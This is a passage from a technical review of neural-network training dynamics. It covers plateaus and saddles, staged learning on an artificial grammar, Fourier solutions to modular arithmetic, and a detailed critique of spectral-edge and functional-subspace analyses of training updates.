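$$\left\langle p_\theta - p_{\text{true}},\;\frac{\partial \ln p_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right\rangle.$$

The left side is the error in the model's predicted probabilities, and the right side is how changing the parameter would change the logarithms of those probabilities. In the earlier example of two tokens that each repeat with probability 0.9, the unigram predictor's probability for A is 0.4 too low after A and 0.4 too high after B. These errors cancel for any parameter that changes the prediction by the same amount after both tokens, so only a parameter that acts differently after A than after B can have a non-zero gradient.

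At the simpler solutions, the head that should retrieve the missing token outputs nothing, and the second layer doesn't use that head's part of the vector. Changing either one alone has no effect, so the gradient for both is zero. Two small weights in the linear network have the same problem.

The other heads are stuck because their attention weights are so large that the softmax is saturated. Positions with the wrong history get almost no attention, and a small change in the parameters hardly alters this. The plateau therefore depends on some weights being very small and others very large.

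The proof assumes orthogonal token embeddings, a fixed value matrix in the second layer, unlimited training data and no weight decay. It also relies on the limit of infinitely long sequences and large weights. The large-weight limit is less of a problem, because the weights' contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as they grow. With short sequences, the counts are only rough estimates of the true probabilities, and it isn't clear which predictor a trained transformer computes.

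The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches these points or how long it stays there. Varre and colleagues tested this on trigram sequences of length 32 with a five-token vocabulary. At first, both first-layer heads attended evenly to all earlier tokens. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, so one duplicated the other. Finally, one head shifted to the token two positions back, and the loss dropped again. In a four-gram task, the loss plateaued at the levels reached by the shorter n-gram counters.

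These results agree well with the theory, but the trigram run used Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. With Adam, a small gradient doesn't necessarily mean a small step, so the theorem can't fully explain the length of the plateaus.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the order of the stages either. Under some further assumptions, a predictor that uses only the token two places back is also nearly stationary, and in this task that token is as informative as the previous one. But in natural text, nearby tokens are usually more informative about the next one, so the data would favour learning short n-grams before long ones.

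### Why matching tokens takes longer than looking back

Two other theories describe how the weights change during training. In *Focus and Dilution* (2026), the model starts near a saddle with all its weights at a small scale $\varepsilon$, and the first stage lasts for a time proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The query and key weights stay at roughly their starting size during this stage, because near zero they have no effect on the loss by themselves. Until they grow, attention is almost uniform, so the model can use information about which tokens occur in the context but can't select among them.

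*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) analyses a simplified model that first learns to predict from the last few tokens and later forms an induction head. Attention by position begins to change at an ordinary speed, but the weight for matching tokens by their content grows in proportion to its own size. That weight starts small, so even though it grows exponentially, it stays too small to matter for a long time, and the model's performance plateaus before suddenly improving.

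This could help to explain why language models learn common n-grams before they form induction heads, since an n-gram predictor needs only the tokens at fixed distances. Here the order comes mainly from the architecture and the initialisation. In real text, the data probably contribute to the same order, because n-grams are useful in almost every sentence, while copying is useful only where something recurs.

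### Plateaus calculated in advance

In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models*, Parley calculated what the loss should be at each stage, then compared those values with training runs. The data came from an artificial grammar with three levels of rules and eight symbols per level. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level, and the last level of rules produces the tokens. Sentences have 8 to 27 tokens, and the model has to predict the final one.

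The test used only sentences in which every symbol branches into three. There are about $10^{16}$ of these, far too many to memorise, and only about one training sentence in 8,000 has this shape. The model therefore has to learn the rules, including the hidden symbols above the tokens.

The last two visible tokens reduce the eight possible endings, but they leave an ambiguity. The final three tokens may come from one three-way rule, or the final two may come from a two-way rule with an unrelated token before them. Each reading allows two endings on average. If $v$ is the number of symbols and $f$ the share of all possible combinations that the rules allow, the loss is approximately

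$$\ln(vf) + (1-f)\ln 2$$

when the model can't tell the two readings apart, and $\ln(vf)$ when it can. The second term is less than $\ln 2$ because some endings fit both readings.

With more levels of rules, the model can exclude more endings. If $N_{L-1}$ endings are possible on average when it knows the rules of $L-1$ levels, then with one more level the number is

$$N_L = 1 + (v-1)\,\frac{m N_{L-1}-1}{v^3-1},$$

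where $m$ is the number of three-way rules for each symbol. The 1 stands for the correct ending, and the rest is the expected number of wrong ones that still fit. With $v=8$, $f=1/4$, $m=16$ and $N_1=2$, these formulas give the following losses. They are approximate, since the formulas for the trigram losses hold for large vocabularies.

| What the model can use | Loss in nats | Hidden symbol it needs |
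|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.08 | None |
| Last two tokens, reading unknown | 1.21 | None |
| Last two tokens, reading known | 0.69 | The one above tokens 22–24 |
| Two levels of rules | 0.35 | The one above tokens 19–21 |
| All three levels | 0.26 | The one above tokens 1–9 |

The learning curves had clear stages at losses close to the calculated ones. Parley then trained linear probes to read the hidden symbols from the internal states of four checkpoints, one from each stage after the initial guessing. The symbol above tokens 22–24 became readable first, and the one above tokens 1–9 last, in line with the table.

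The checkpoints came from stages already visible in the loss curve, so the probes can't show whether the hidden symbols became readable suddenly. Probes alone also can't show that the model uses these symbols, but a model that reaches the calculated loss must be using some equivalent of the missing information.

The strength of the correlations determines the order of the stages. Deeper hidden symbols have a weaker statistical connection to the final token, so the model needs more examples to detect it. Each symbol also has eight times as many three-way rules as two-way rules, which makes each three-way rule harder to learn. The theory gives the height of each plateau but not yet its length for this task. The four checkpoints, at steps 1,024, 16,384, 262,144 and 2,097,152, show how much longer the later stages took.

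The model needs enough layers to reach the last stage. Three-layer transformers never reached the best possible loss on the varied sentences, even with wider layers and about 10 million steps. Six layers were enough, and twelve gave almost the same curve. Three layers were enough when all sentences had the same shape, so the extra depth seems necessary for working out how each sentence branches.

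### From a few strengths to a continuum

All these tasks have a small number of regularities, and each one affects a large share of the predictions. In the grammar, for instance, every rule of a given type is equally likely, so correlations at the same level have similar strengths, while strengths at different levels differ widely. In natural text, correlation strengths vary almost continuously. Some word pairs are thousands of times as common as others, and many rare pairs are less useful than common triples.

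Suppose the components of the linear network have strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and all start at 0.000001. The first three rises are separate, meaning that each reaches 90% before the next reaches 10%. The fourth begins before the third has finished, and later rises overlap more. Ten separate rises would require a starting value of about $3\times10^{-20}$, or two weights of about $2\times10^{-10}$ each. A continuum of strengths should therefore produce a few early stages at most, followed by smooth improvement.

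*Position* (2025) describes a similar model in which skills have power-law frequencies, as in Michaud and colleagues' theory, but the network learns each skill along an S-shaped curve instead of in a single jump. The model matched the learning curves of a two-layer nonlinear network on artificial parity tasks.

This agrees with the evidence from text, where models approach the n-gram solutions in order but don't settle at any of them. It may also explain why single tokens improve more abruptly than the total loss. The sigmoid that Wang, Yang and colleagues fitted to the losses of single tokens has the same form as the rise of a component in the linear network, but many other processes also produce sigmoids. The linear theory more specifically predicts that rises that start later should last longer, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps before they start.

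Induction heads are the most likely place for a real pause in a language model, because their general copying rule acts like one strong component. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers haven't fully established how attention head specialisation relates to saddle-to-saddle dynamics in realistic transformers. The sharp overall change can also be the sum of gradual contributions from many heads.

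Changing the initialisation would test the saddle explanation more directly. In the linear network, starting each component 1,000 times smaller delays its rise by about $3.5\tau/s$, so weak components are delayed most, but each rise takes as long as before. In the Bayesian free-energy account, the timing of a switch depends on the amount of data and not on where gradient descent begins. If smaller initial weights lengthened the pause before induction heads form in a language model without slowing the rise, that would be good evidence that the model had been escaping from a saddle.

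## What are the functional subspaces found in modular arithmetic?

When a model leaves a plateau, it has usually started to compute something new, but in natural language tasks it is hard to say exactly what. This is easier in modular arithmetic, because mathematicians know that sine and cosine waves over the input numbers solve it. Researchers can therefore check which waves a finished network uses and which ones training updates affect.

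### Adding numbers on a circle

Addition modulo $p$, which keeps only the remainder after division by $p$, works like a clock. On a circle with $p$ evenly spaced positions, adding $b$ to $a$ means starting at position $a$ and moving on by $b$ positions. A network can represent $a$ by the coordinates of its position, and it can also go round the circle $k$ times as fast, which gives the coordinates

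$$\cos(w_k a),\quad \sin(w_k a),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{p}.$$

These waves are the Fourier modes of frequency $k$. Any function of a number modulo $p$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of them. Frequencies $k$ and $p-k$ have the same cosine, so an odd $p$ has $(p-1)/2$ different frequencies, which is 56 for $p=113$ and 48 for $p=97$.

The waves are useful because of a standard identity for angles, here with $x=w_k a$ and $y=w_k b$:

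$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y.$$

A network that can multiply waves of $a$ by waves of $b$ can therefore get waves of the sum. Nanda and colleagues found that their network does this, and that it scores each possible answer $c$ by approximately

$$\text{logit}(c)\approx\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\left(w_k(a+b-c)\right).$$

Every wave in this sum is highest at the right answer. A single frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With $p=113$, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answers 0.998. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because the waves don't all peak together anywhere else.

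The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a single frequency explains most of the neuron's activity. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies in the logits, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful. Four more networks with other random seeds used three or four frequencies each, and no two networks used the same set.

### How a network selects its frequencies

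The differences between seeds suggest that the initial weights determine which frequencies remain after training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in a two-layer network without attention, using $p=23$ and 512 neurons. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all 11 frequencies and ends with one.

Within a neuron, each frequency has a magnitude $\alpha$ and phase $\phi$ in the input weights, and a magnitude $\beta$ and phase $\psi$ in the output weights. While the weights are small, the frequencies grow independently. With a quadratic activation function, each one lowers the loss roughly in proportion to

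$$\alpha^2\beta\cos(2\phi-\psi).$$

A frequency therefore grows fastest if it is already large and its output phase is close to twice its input phase. As a simplified example, suppose two frequencies start with the same magnitudes, with $\beta$ at 0.01, but one is aligned and the other is 60 degrees off. If the phases stayed fixed, $\beta$ for the first would reach 1 while $\beta$ for the second was still about 0.02. In training, the phases also rotate towards alignment, so the second would grow somewhat faster than this, but a small early advantage would still become large.

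Different frequencies dominate different neurons, and in this wide network every frequency dominated at least one neuron. The transformers of Nanda and colleagues kept only a handful of the 56 frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes the same contrast in earlier work, where one-layer MLPs found about $p/2$ frequencies, which is all of them, and one-layer transformers found far fewer. The number of frequencies learned therefore depends on the network as well as the task.

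He and colleagues also held out a quarter of the pairs and added weight decay, which produced grokking. All the frequencies in a neuron grew during memorisation, at different rates. Weight decay then removed the weaker ones, and the test loss fell sharply as it did. During memorisation, the network first fitted pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, such as (3, 5) and (5, 3), while its accuracy on the other training pairs dropped to zero. It learned those afterwards.

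### Learning one function at a time

Similar results hold for groups in general. A group is a set of reversible operations, such as additions modulo $p$ or the rotations and reflections of a triangle, in which combining any two gives another in the set. Its irreducible representations, its simplest building blocks, are sets of matrices that multiply the same way the operations combine. For addition modulo $p$, they are the Fourier modes. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves, for any finite group and almost any random start, that each neuron in the network it studies settles on one irreducible representation.

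Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, prove that a two-layer network can also learn these representations one after another. Its neurons start close to zero and slowly turn towards whichever representation would reduce the remaining error most. Some of them then grow quickly, the loss drops, and the rest turn towards the next representation. For a sequence of $m$ group elements, the next one is the representation $\rho$ with the highest value of

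$$\frac{\lVert\hat x[\rho]\rVert^{m+1}}{(C_\rho n_\rho)^{(m-1)/2}}.$$

Here $\hat x[\rho]$ measures how strongly $\rho$ is present in the vectors that encode the group elements, $n_\rho$ is the size of its matrices, and $C_\rho$ is 1 if $\rho$ is real and 2 otherwise. For sums of two numbers, a frequency that is twice as strong in the encoding scores eight times as high. The advantage of smaller matrices grows with sequence length. A real representation with matrices of size 1 scores 1.4 times as high as an equally strong real representation with matrices of size 2 for pairs, and 4 times as high for sequences of five.

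When every number is a separate token, all the frequencies in modular addition are equally strong and have equal scores. The encoding therefore favors no frequency, which fits the finding that which frequencies the model learns depends on the random seed.

This is the clearest case of stages defined by functions, since the network adds a known function of the inputs with each drop in the loss. It doesn't involve grokking. The proof assumes that the network trains on all possible sequences, starts from vanishingly small weights, has a polynomial activation function and has no ties between the scores.

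### Multiplication on a different circle

Multiplication modulo a prime also becomes addition on a circle if one relabels the nonzero numbers. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except zero is a power of 3. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, one can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives $3^6=1$. This matches the usual product, 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The exponent is called the number's discrete logarithm, and multiplying nonzero numbers modulo $p$ is the same as adding their discrete logarithms modulo $p-1$.

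Looking for waves over the wrong labels can hide a simple solution. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on modular multiplication use nearly all the ordinary frequencies, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that only a few remain when the waves are measured over discrete logarithms. The choice of labels also affects when structure becomes visible. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) studies this effect during grokking, using groups that include the permutations of five objects.

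### From updates to functions

All these results concern what the weights contain. Xu's April 2026 paper examines what the updates change. It uses two-layer transformers with about 290,000 parameters and six operations modulo 97, with three seeds each. Half of all pairs are for training. Four operations grok: $a+b$, $a-b$, $ab$ and $a^2+b^2$. The method has five steps:

1. Take 20 successive updates to the attention weights. Each update $\delta\theta_i$ is a list of 131,072 numbers.
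2. Compute the inner product of every pair of updates. The resulting 20-by-20 table is the Gram matrix, $G_{ij}=\langle\delta\theta_i,\delta\theta_j\rangle$.
3. Find its eigenvalues $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, which give the amount of movement along each of a set of perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2,\dots$ in parameter space. The spectral edge is where the ratio $\sigma_k/\sigma_{k+1}$ is largest, after a weighting for how much of the movement lies above it.
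4. Shift the weights slightly along $v_k$, by 0.5% of the size of all the attention weights. For every input pair, record the change $\Delta h_k$ in the residual stream after the last layer, and its squared length $f_k(a,b)=\lVert\Delta h_k(a,b)\rVert^2$.
5. Average $f_k$ over all pairs with the same sum, which leaves 97 numbers. Then find how much of their variation belongs to each frequency. The largest share is the Fourier concentration $F$.

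The function $f_k$ is the functional mode, and the functional subspace is the span of the modes for the directions above the edge. The method leaves out the MLP weights, so it covers a little less than half of the parameters.

### The gap in the updates

Xu tracks the edge over time by comparing the gap $\sigma_2-\sigma_3$ early in training with the gap after grokking. The control runs either had no weight decay or used the two operations that never grok, $a^2+ab+b^2$ and $a^3+ab$.

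| Operations | Weight decay | Runs in which the gap fell | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that grok | 1.0 | 12 of 12 | 40-fold |
| The same four | 0 | 0 of 12 | 1.2-fold |
| Two that don't | 1.0 | 1 of 6 | 1.5-fold |
| The same two | 0 | 0 of 6 | 1.1-fold |

The gap fell in all 12 runs that grokked and in only one of the 24 controls. But 18 of those controls had no weight decay, which alone could change the updates. The other six had the same weight decay as the grokking runs but used different operations, and the gap fell in one of them. A falling gap is a good sign of grokking in these networks, but it doesn't separate grokking from weight decay as clearly as the full count suggests.

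It is also unclear what a falling gap means. Xu interprets it as the top two directions separating from the rest, but a smaller difference between $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$ by itself means that the second and third directions have become closer in strength. The eigenvalues also grow with the square of the update size, so if every update became 6.3 times smaller, every gap would shrink 40-fold with no change in the eigenvalues' relative sizes. The ratio $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ would show whether the top two directions had separated from the rest.

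Networks also need movement outside the dominant directions to grok. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) summarises earlier experiments on the same operations, where a single direction accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance in the path of the weights. Suppressing the part of the gradient perpendicular to the dominant directions still prevented grokking, although these directions come from the whole path rather than from 20 updates.

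The timing doesn't hold across tasks either. In modular arithmetic and a task about nested brackets, the main direction's share of the variance began to fall before the network generalised. In SCAN, a task in which networks translate commands like "jump twice" into actions, it began to fall afterwards.

### What the functional modes look like

The Fourier results differ considerably between the four tasks:

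| Task | Waves over | Peak frequencies of $v_1$, $v_2$, $v_3$ | Highest $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | Sums | 26, 26, 25 | 0.40 |
| $ab$ | Sums of discrete logarithms | 29, 29, 29 | 0.32 |
| $a-b$ | Differences | 16, 6, 32 | 0.19 |
| $a^2+b^2$ | Five choices tried | No clear peak | About 0.15 |

For addition, $F$ averaged 0.29 for the three directions above the edge and 0.18 for those below it, which Xu calls the bulk. The first principal component of $\Delta h_1$, the direction in which this change varies most across inputs, had a higher concentration, 0.67 at frequency 26.

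Multiplication provides the best evidence that the choice of waves matters. With grouping by the ordinary product, no direction had an $F$ above 0.11, and the peaks were scattered. Using discrete logarithms instead moved all three peaks to frequency 29 and raised $F$ for $v_1$ from 0.054 to 0.32. The same change reduced addition's concentration to between a fifth and a third of its earlier value. A method that produced peaks in any basis would not show these opposite effects.

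For subtraction, $F$ was about 0.16 both above and below the edge, so the directions above the edge were no more wave-like than those below it. Xu reports this as a negative result. The result is surprising because subtraction is addition with $b$ replaced by $-b$. If the method reliably found the functions a network uses, it should work about equally well for both.

For $a^2+b^2$, none of the five sets of waves gave a dominant frequency. The identity $a^2+b^2=(a+b)^2-2ab$ suggests that a network might combine addition with multiplication. Xu therefore tried to predict $\Delta h_k$ by regression from additive waves, multiplicative waves and products of the two, which are called cross-terms. The table shows the share of variance explained, $R^2$:

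| Task | Additive and multiplicative waves | With cross-terms |
|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 0.18–0.31 | 0.29–0.40 |
| $ab$ | 0.12–0.27 | 0.23–0.37 |
| $a^2+b^2$ | 0.03–0.04 | 0.15–0.16 |

Cross-terms add about 0.1 to $R^2$ for every task. Xu concludes that they help specifically with $a^2+b^2$, where $R^2$ rises fourfold, but that ratio is large because $R^2$ started low. Some of the gain may also come from simply having more inputs, since even irrelevant ones improve a regression's fit to the data used to fit it. With 9,409 pairs of numbers, about 1,000 irrelevant inputs would add roughly 0.1 in an ordinary regression. Replacing the cross-terms with the same number of random inputs would show how much of the gain is real.

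### Heads, activations and sparse features

Xu also looked for the dominant directions with three standard tools and did not find them. Xu first tested whether each direction lies mainly in one attention head. The largest share in any one block of weights was about 0.14, just above the 0.125 expected if a direction were spread evenly across eight heads. However, the definition divides each head into four weight matrices, which makes 32 blocks with an even share of 0.031. If 0.14 is the share of one such block, it is more than four times the even share, so the direction is not evenly spread, though it is still far from localised.

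In the second test, the change $\Delta h_k$ had an effective rank of about 40 out of a possible 128, so it was spread over many directions in activation space. The third test used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent an internal state with a few active features from a large set. Xu compared the 20 features that each dominant direction affected most. Their overlap ranged from 0.25 to 0.60, no more than for random directions in parameter space.

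These failures show that the directions don't correspond to single heads or features. The claim that they correspond to functions over the inputs still depends on whether the Fourier peaks are real.

### How much concentration would noise produce?

Several further checks are possible from the published numbers, though they do not appear in Xu's paper. The paper compares $F$ with a baseline of 0.021, the share that each frequency would have if all were equally strong. By that standard, addition's highest value of 0.40 is 19 times the baseline. But $F$ is the largest of 48 shares, and in noise the largest share is always above average. If the 97 averages were white noise, the expected value of $F$ would be

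$$\frac{1}{48}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{48}\right)\approx 0.093.$$

The highest value is thus about 4 times what noise gives on average. The same model gives the probability that noise alone would reach each direction's concentration:

| Direction for addition | Peak frequency | $F$ | Probability from white noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$, above the edge | 26 | 0.33 | Less than one in a million |
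| $v_2$, above the edge | 26 | 0.16 | 1.3% |
| $v_3$, above the edge | 25 | 0.40 | Less than one in a million |
| $v_4$, below the edge | 8 | 0.18 | 0.4% |
| $v_5$, below the edge | 26 | 0.12 | 12% |

So $v_1$ and $v_3$ have real structure, and the result for multiplication in the discrete-log basis holds for the same reason. The evidence for $v_2$ alone is weaker than for $v_4$, which lies below the edge. The values for $a^2+b^2$ are close to what noise could produce.

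White noise is a lenient comparison because a trained network may respond more strongly to some inputs whichever way its weights move. The average response to an input along a random direction is proportional to the network's overall sensitivity to weight changes on that input. If that sensitivity varied with the sum at frequency 26, many unrelated directions would show the same frequency. There is a hint of this in the data, since $v_5$ also peaks at 26, and 26 is among the three strongest frequencies for $v_4$. Repeating the Fourier analysis with random directions would show whether this happens. Xu used random directions to check the sparse features but reports no such check for the Fourier peaks.

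$F$ also doesn't measure how much the response depends on the sum, because averaging over pairs with the same sum removes all other variation before $F$ is calculated. A response that hardly depended on the sum could still have an $F$ of 0.40 if that small dependence were mostly one wave. In the regressions for addition, additive waves explain 17% to 29% of the variance in $\Delta h_k$, so the dependence is substantial but far from complete.

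### Different directions, different functions

A subspace should not depend on which directions one uses to describe it. The functional subspace does, because $f$ is the square of the response. For a mixture of two directions, $\alpha v_1+\beta v_2$, the response function to first order is

$$f=\alpha^2 f_1+\beta^2 f_2+2\alpha\beta\,\langle\Delta h_1,\Delta h_2\rangle.$$

The last term is generally not in the span of $f_1$ and $f_2$. Suppose, for instance, that all the change happens along one direction of the residual stream, with $\Delta h_1=\cos(wq)$ and $\Delta h_2=\sin(wq)$, where $q$ is the sum. Then

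$$f_1=\tfrac12\left(1+\cos 2wq\right),\qquad f_2=\tfrac12\left(1-\cos 2wq\right),$$

and their span contains constants and multiples of $\cos 2wq$. Rotating the two directions by 45 degrees leaves the plane of updates unchanged, but the new functions are

$$\tfrac12\left(1+\sin 2wq\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12\left(1-\sin 2wq\right).$$

Their span contains $\sin 2wq$ and no cosine. The updates are the same, but the functional subspace is different.

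When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, the corresponding directions are almost arbitrary within their plane, and a slightly different window of updates could rotate them. This would affect $v_2$ and $v_3$ if $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$ move closer together relative to their size. One solution is to use all the products $\langle\Delta h_i,\Delta h_j\rangle$, including those between different directions. Three directions then give up to six functions, whose span doesn't change when the directions are rotated.

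Squaring also changes frequencies. In the example, the response has frequency $w$ but the functional modes have frequency $2w$. A peak at 26 in $f$ could therefore come from a wave of frequency 13 in the response. This seems unlikely for $v_1$ in the addition task, because the first principal component of $\Delta h_1$, which is not squared, also peaks at 26. It remains possible for subtraction, since 32 is twice 16, although that could be a coincidence.

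The span of three functions has at most three dimensions, so the functional subspace is low-dimensional by definition, even if the functions look like noise. The small dimension is therefore not evidence that the network learned something simple for $a^2+b^2$, where no simple description of the functions works well.

### Are these the frequencies that the network uses?

Xu argues that the same frequencies appear in the finished weights and in the updates, so the frequencies are selected during training. However, Xu gives no spectrum of the finished weights for the networks whose updates were measured, and instead credits Nanda and colleagues with finding frequency 25 in addition modulo 97. But their main network uses modulus 113, and their tests of other moduli use 53, 109 and 401. Even a match with another network would be weak evidence, because the frequencies change with the seed.

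The test of the gap used three seeds per operation, but all the published spectra come from seed 42. One network per task can't show whether the dominant updates follow the frequencies of their own network. Spectra from the other two seeds could test this. If the updates do follow those frequencies, the peak frequency should change from seed to seed and match the weights in each network.

The spectra also come from checkpoints after grokking, when the network has its solution and the updates partly maintain it against weight decay. Updates that maintain a wave would show that wave's frequency whether or not similar updates had built it. Xu reports one strong peak for addition at the grokking transition, about 33 times the uniform baseline at frequency 25. This is better evidence for selection during training, but it comes from only one direction.

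### Does one task reuse another's function?

Xu also trained one network on addition, multiplication and $a^2+b^2$ together. The tasks shared all the transformer layers but had separate output layers. Addition grokked at step 17,900, multiplication at step 24,800 and $a^2+b^2$ at step 30,500. For $a^2+b^2$, the concentration at frequency 26 was 0.20, compared with 0.09 in a network trained on that task alone, where the highest additive peak was at frequency 17. Because 26 is also the frequency found for addition, Xu takes this as evidence that the harder task reuses the function learned for addition.

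The order of learning fits this idea, but the measurement can't confirm it. The response $f$ comes from the residual stream at the end of the trunk, which also has to support addition, so an additive frequency would appear there even if the output layer for $a^2+b^2$ ignored it. An ablation could test for reuse directly by removing frequency 26 from the trunk's output and measuring whether accuracy on $a^2+b^2$ falls. Xu proposes training $a^2+b^2$ with only addition or only multiplication to find out which task contributes which function.

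### From modes to stages

Xu calls the Fourier concentrations moderate, accepts that $R^2=0.16$ leaves most of $a^2+b^2$ unexplained, and doesn't claim that the results hold beyond modular arithmetic. The paper's two conjectures, that training favours a task's natural functions and that shared training promotes their reuse, remain unproven. Neither predicts which frequencies a network will select, or how many.

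The experiments also don't yet divide training into stages. In a functional stage, one mode would dominate the updates for a while before another replaced it, as happens with the representations in the linear order of drops that Marchetti and colleagues describe. To show this in a grokking network, researchers would have to compute the modes at many checkpoints before and after the transition and track how the functions change. The network trained on three tasks would be a good place to start, because its tasks grok thousands of steps apart and the expected functions for the first two are already known.

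## Do language models learn through functional subspaces of the same kind?

Xu's April paper leaves this question open, and nobody seems to have measured functional modes in a language model yet. Xu has found dominant update directions in two language models but did not test which inputs they affect. The remaining evidence is indirect and suggests that data mostly determine the order in which language models learn, whereas chance largely determines which frequencies a network uses for modular addition. The same underlying dynamics could still produce both.

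### Dominant directions in two language models

Xu studied language models in two papers from March 2026, one mainly empirical and the other mainly theoretical. For the empirical paper, *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026), Xu trained a 51-million-parameter transformer for 10,000 steps on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, in four runs with different seeds. An update is the difference between two checkpoints 200 steps apart, and each window holds ten updates. The singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are the square roots of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues.

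The ratio $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ followed the same course in all four runs. It started at about 1.2 and rose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while the model made 70% to 80% of its total improvement on held-out text. It stayed near its peak, between 1.6 and 1.9, until about step 7,000, then fell below 1.2 at step 7,500, give or take 300. Xu concludes that a steady drift and an oscillation are the two dominant directions.

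The other model was GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. It trained on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, until step 17,600, and then on another collection called OpenWebText. In this model, $\sigma_3/\sigma_4$ was the ratio that followed the loss most closely, so Xu counts three dominant directions. The ratio dropped abruptly after the switch to OpenWebText, and its steepest change came within 200 steps of the switch.

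The theoretical paper, *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), developed equations for how such gaps open and close. It also reports that the number of dominant directions depends on the optimiser. On the TinyStories model, AdamW gives two, while Muon, which orthogonalises its updates, gives one.

### What the measurements lack

The most important gap is that neither paper identifies a function over inputs for the language models. Xu tests how much individual directions matter for the loss, but the test covers only modular arithmetic, and it compares a formula with a first-order estimate instead of removing the directions.

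The measurements also miss the period when the known stages occur. A window of ten TinyStories updates spans 2,000 steps, whereas Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer model was closest to bigram statistics after 900 steps. The models differ, so their step counts aren't directly comparable, but a window this long could easily mix several stages. The GPT-2 checkpoints start at step 13,800, when the first phase of training was 78% complete.

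The response to new data is also hard to interpret. When the data changed, the learning rate went from a decaying schedule to a constant value, and training moved to different hardware. The change in learning rate alone could alter the pattern of updates.

The number of directions is also less certain than it looks. For GPT-2, Xu chose $\sigma_3/\sigma_4$ because it had the strongest correlation with the loss, at 0.870. But the next ratio had a correlation of 0.858, and $\sigma_3/\sigma_4$ averaged only 1.08. When Xu instead took the largest ratio in each window, the most common number of directions was two for GPT-2 and one for TinyStories. Xu argues that the largest ratio marks a gap that has already settled, while the next one marks where the training dynamics are changing. That may be right, but Xu chose the ratio for its correlation with the loss, so this correlation can't also be evidence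 that the ratio is meaningful.

The number of dominant directions also depends on the optimiser, which adds to this problem. If each direction stood for one function that the data require, AdamW and Muon should give the same number, unless they led the model to learn different functions or learn them at different times.

### Is the edge a boundary between signal and noise?

Xu interprets the spectral edge differently in the two March papers. Xu first describes it as the boundary between coherent learning and the random noise from training on small batches. In the theoretical paper, Xu rejects this interpretation because all ten singular values are at least eight times a theoretical detection threshold. In the new interpretation, the directions below the edge also contain learning, but it is weaker.

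The published formulas suggest that this comparison can't settle the matter. For $p$ parameters, noise of size $\nu$ in each, and a window of $W$ updates, the threshold is

$$d_{\text{crit}}=\nu\,\bigl(p(W-1)\bigr)^{1/4}.$$

It applies to the strength of a signal before noise is added. The measured singular values include the noise, and pure noise would give values of about $\nu\sqrt p$. Dividing this by the threshold gives

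$$\left(\frac{p}{W-1}\right)^{1/4}\approx 65$$

for both models. The smallest measured singular values were typically 53 to 56 times the threshold and never more than 63 times. Pure noise would therefore have passed the test slightly more easily than the real updates did.

This still doesn't justify the original interpretation, because the weaker singular values vary far more than they would if the noise were equal in all directions. They could reflect uneven noise or weak learning, so a functional test can't treat the directions below the edge as pure noise.

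### Gaps and curves from gradual change

Dominant directions can also appear simply because consecutive updates point in similar directions. Suppose that ten updates have equal length, that the cosine of the angle between neighbours is $\rho$, and that it is $\rho^2$ between updates two apart, $\rho^3$ between updates three apart, and so on. The Gram matrix is then $G_{ij}=\rho^{|i-j|}$, and its singular value ratios are as follows:

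| Cosine between neighbours, $\rho$ | $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ | $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| 0.8 | 1.63 | 1.53 |
| 0.9 | 2.25 | 1.72 |

If neighbouring updates became more alike and later less alike, $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ would rise from about 1.2 to 1.7 and fall again, much as in the TinyStories runs. The strongest direction would be a drift, and the next would be a slow oscillation that reverses once during the window. This could happen without any function entering or leaving the updates.

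Xu argues that the gap isn't an artefact because pure noise would give ratios close to 1. But successive updates are unrelated in pure noise, so the comparison doesn't rule out a direction that turns gradually. Xu has already computed the inner products between updates, which could show how well a simple model of gradual turning fits.

The closest evidence about functions in a language model has a similar weakness. In the first version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues recorded a model's outputs on fixed inputs throughout training. They used principal component analysis to reduce the path of these outputs to a few dimensions, a method they called essential dynamics, and looked for milestones in the shape of the resulting curve.

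Each principal component is a pattern of output changes across inputs, so it resembles a functional mode. Its advantage is that it captures actual changes in the model's outputs, including those caused by the MLP and embedding weights. However, the method does not determine what a component means, and the component's curve can bend even if training has no stages.

A random walk with very many dimensions shows why. If it lasts from time 0 to $T$, its $k$-th principal component follows

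$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{T}\right)$$

and explains a share $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance. The first three components explain 61%, 15% and 7%, so the path looks low-dimensional. Plotting the second against the first gives a parabola that turns halfway through training. The third component turns after one third and two thirds.

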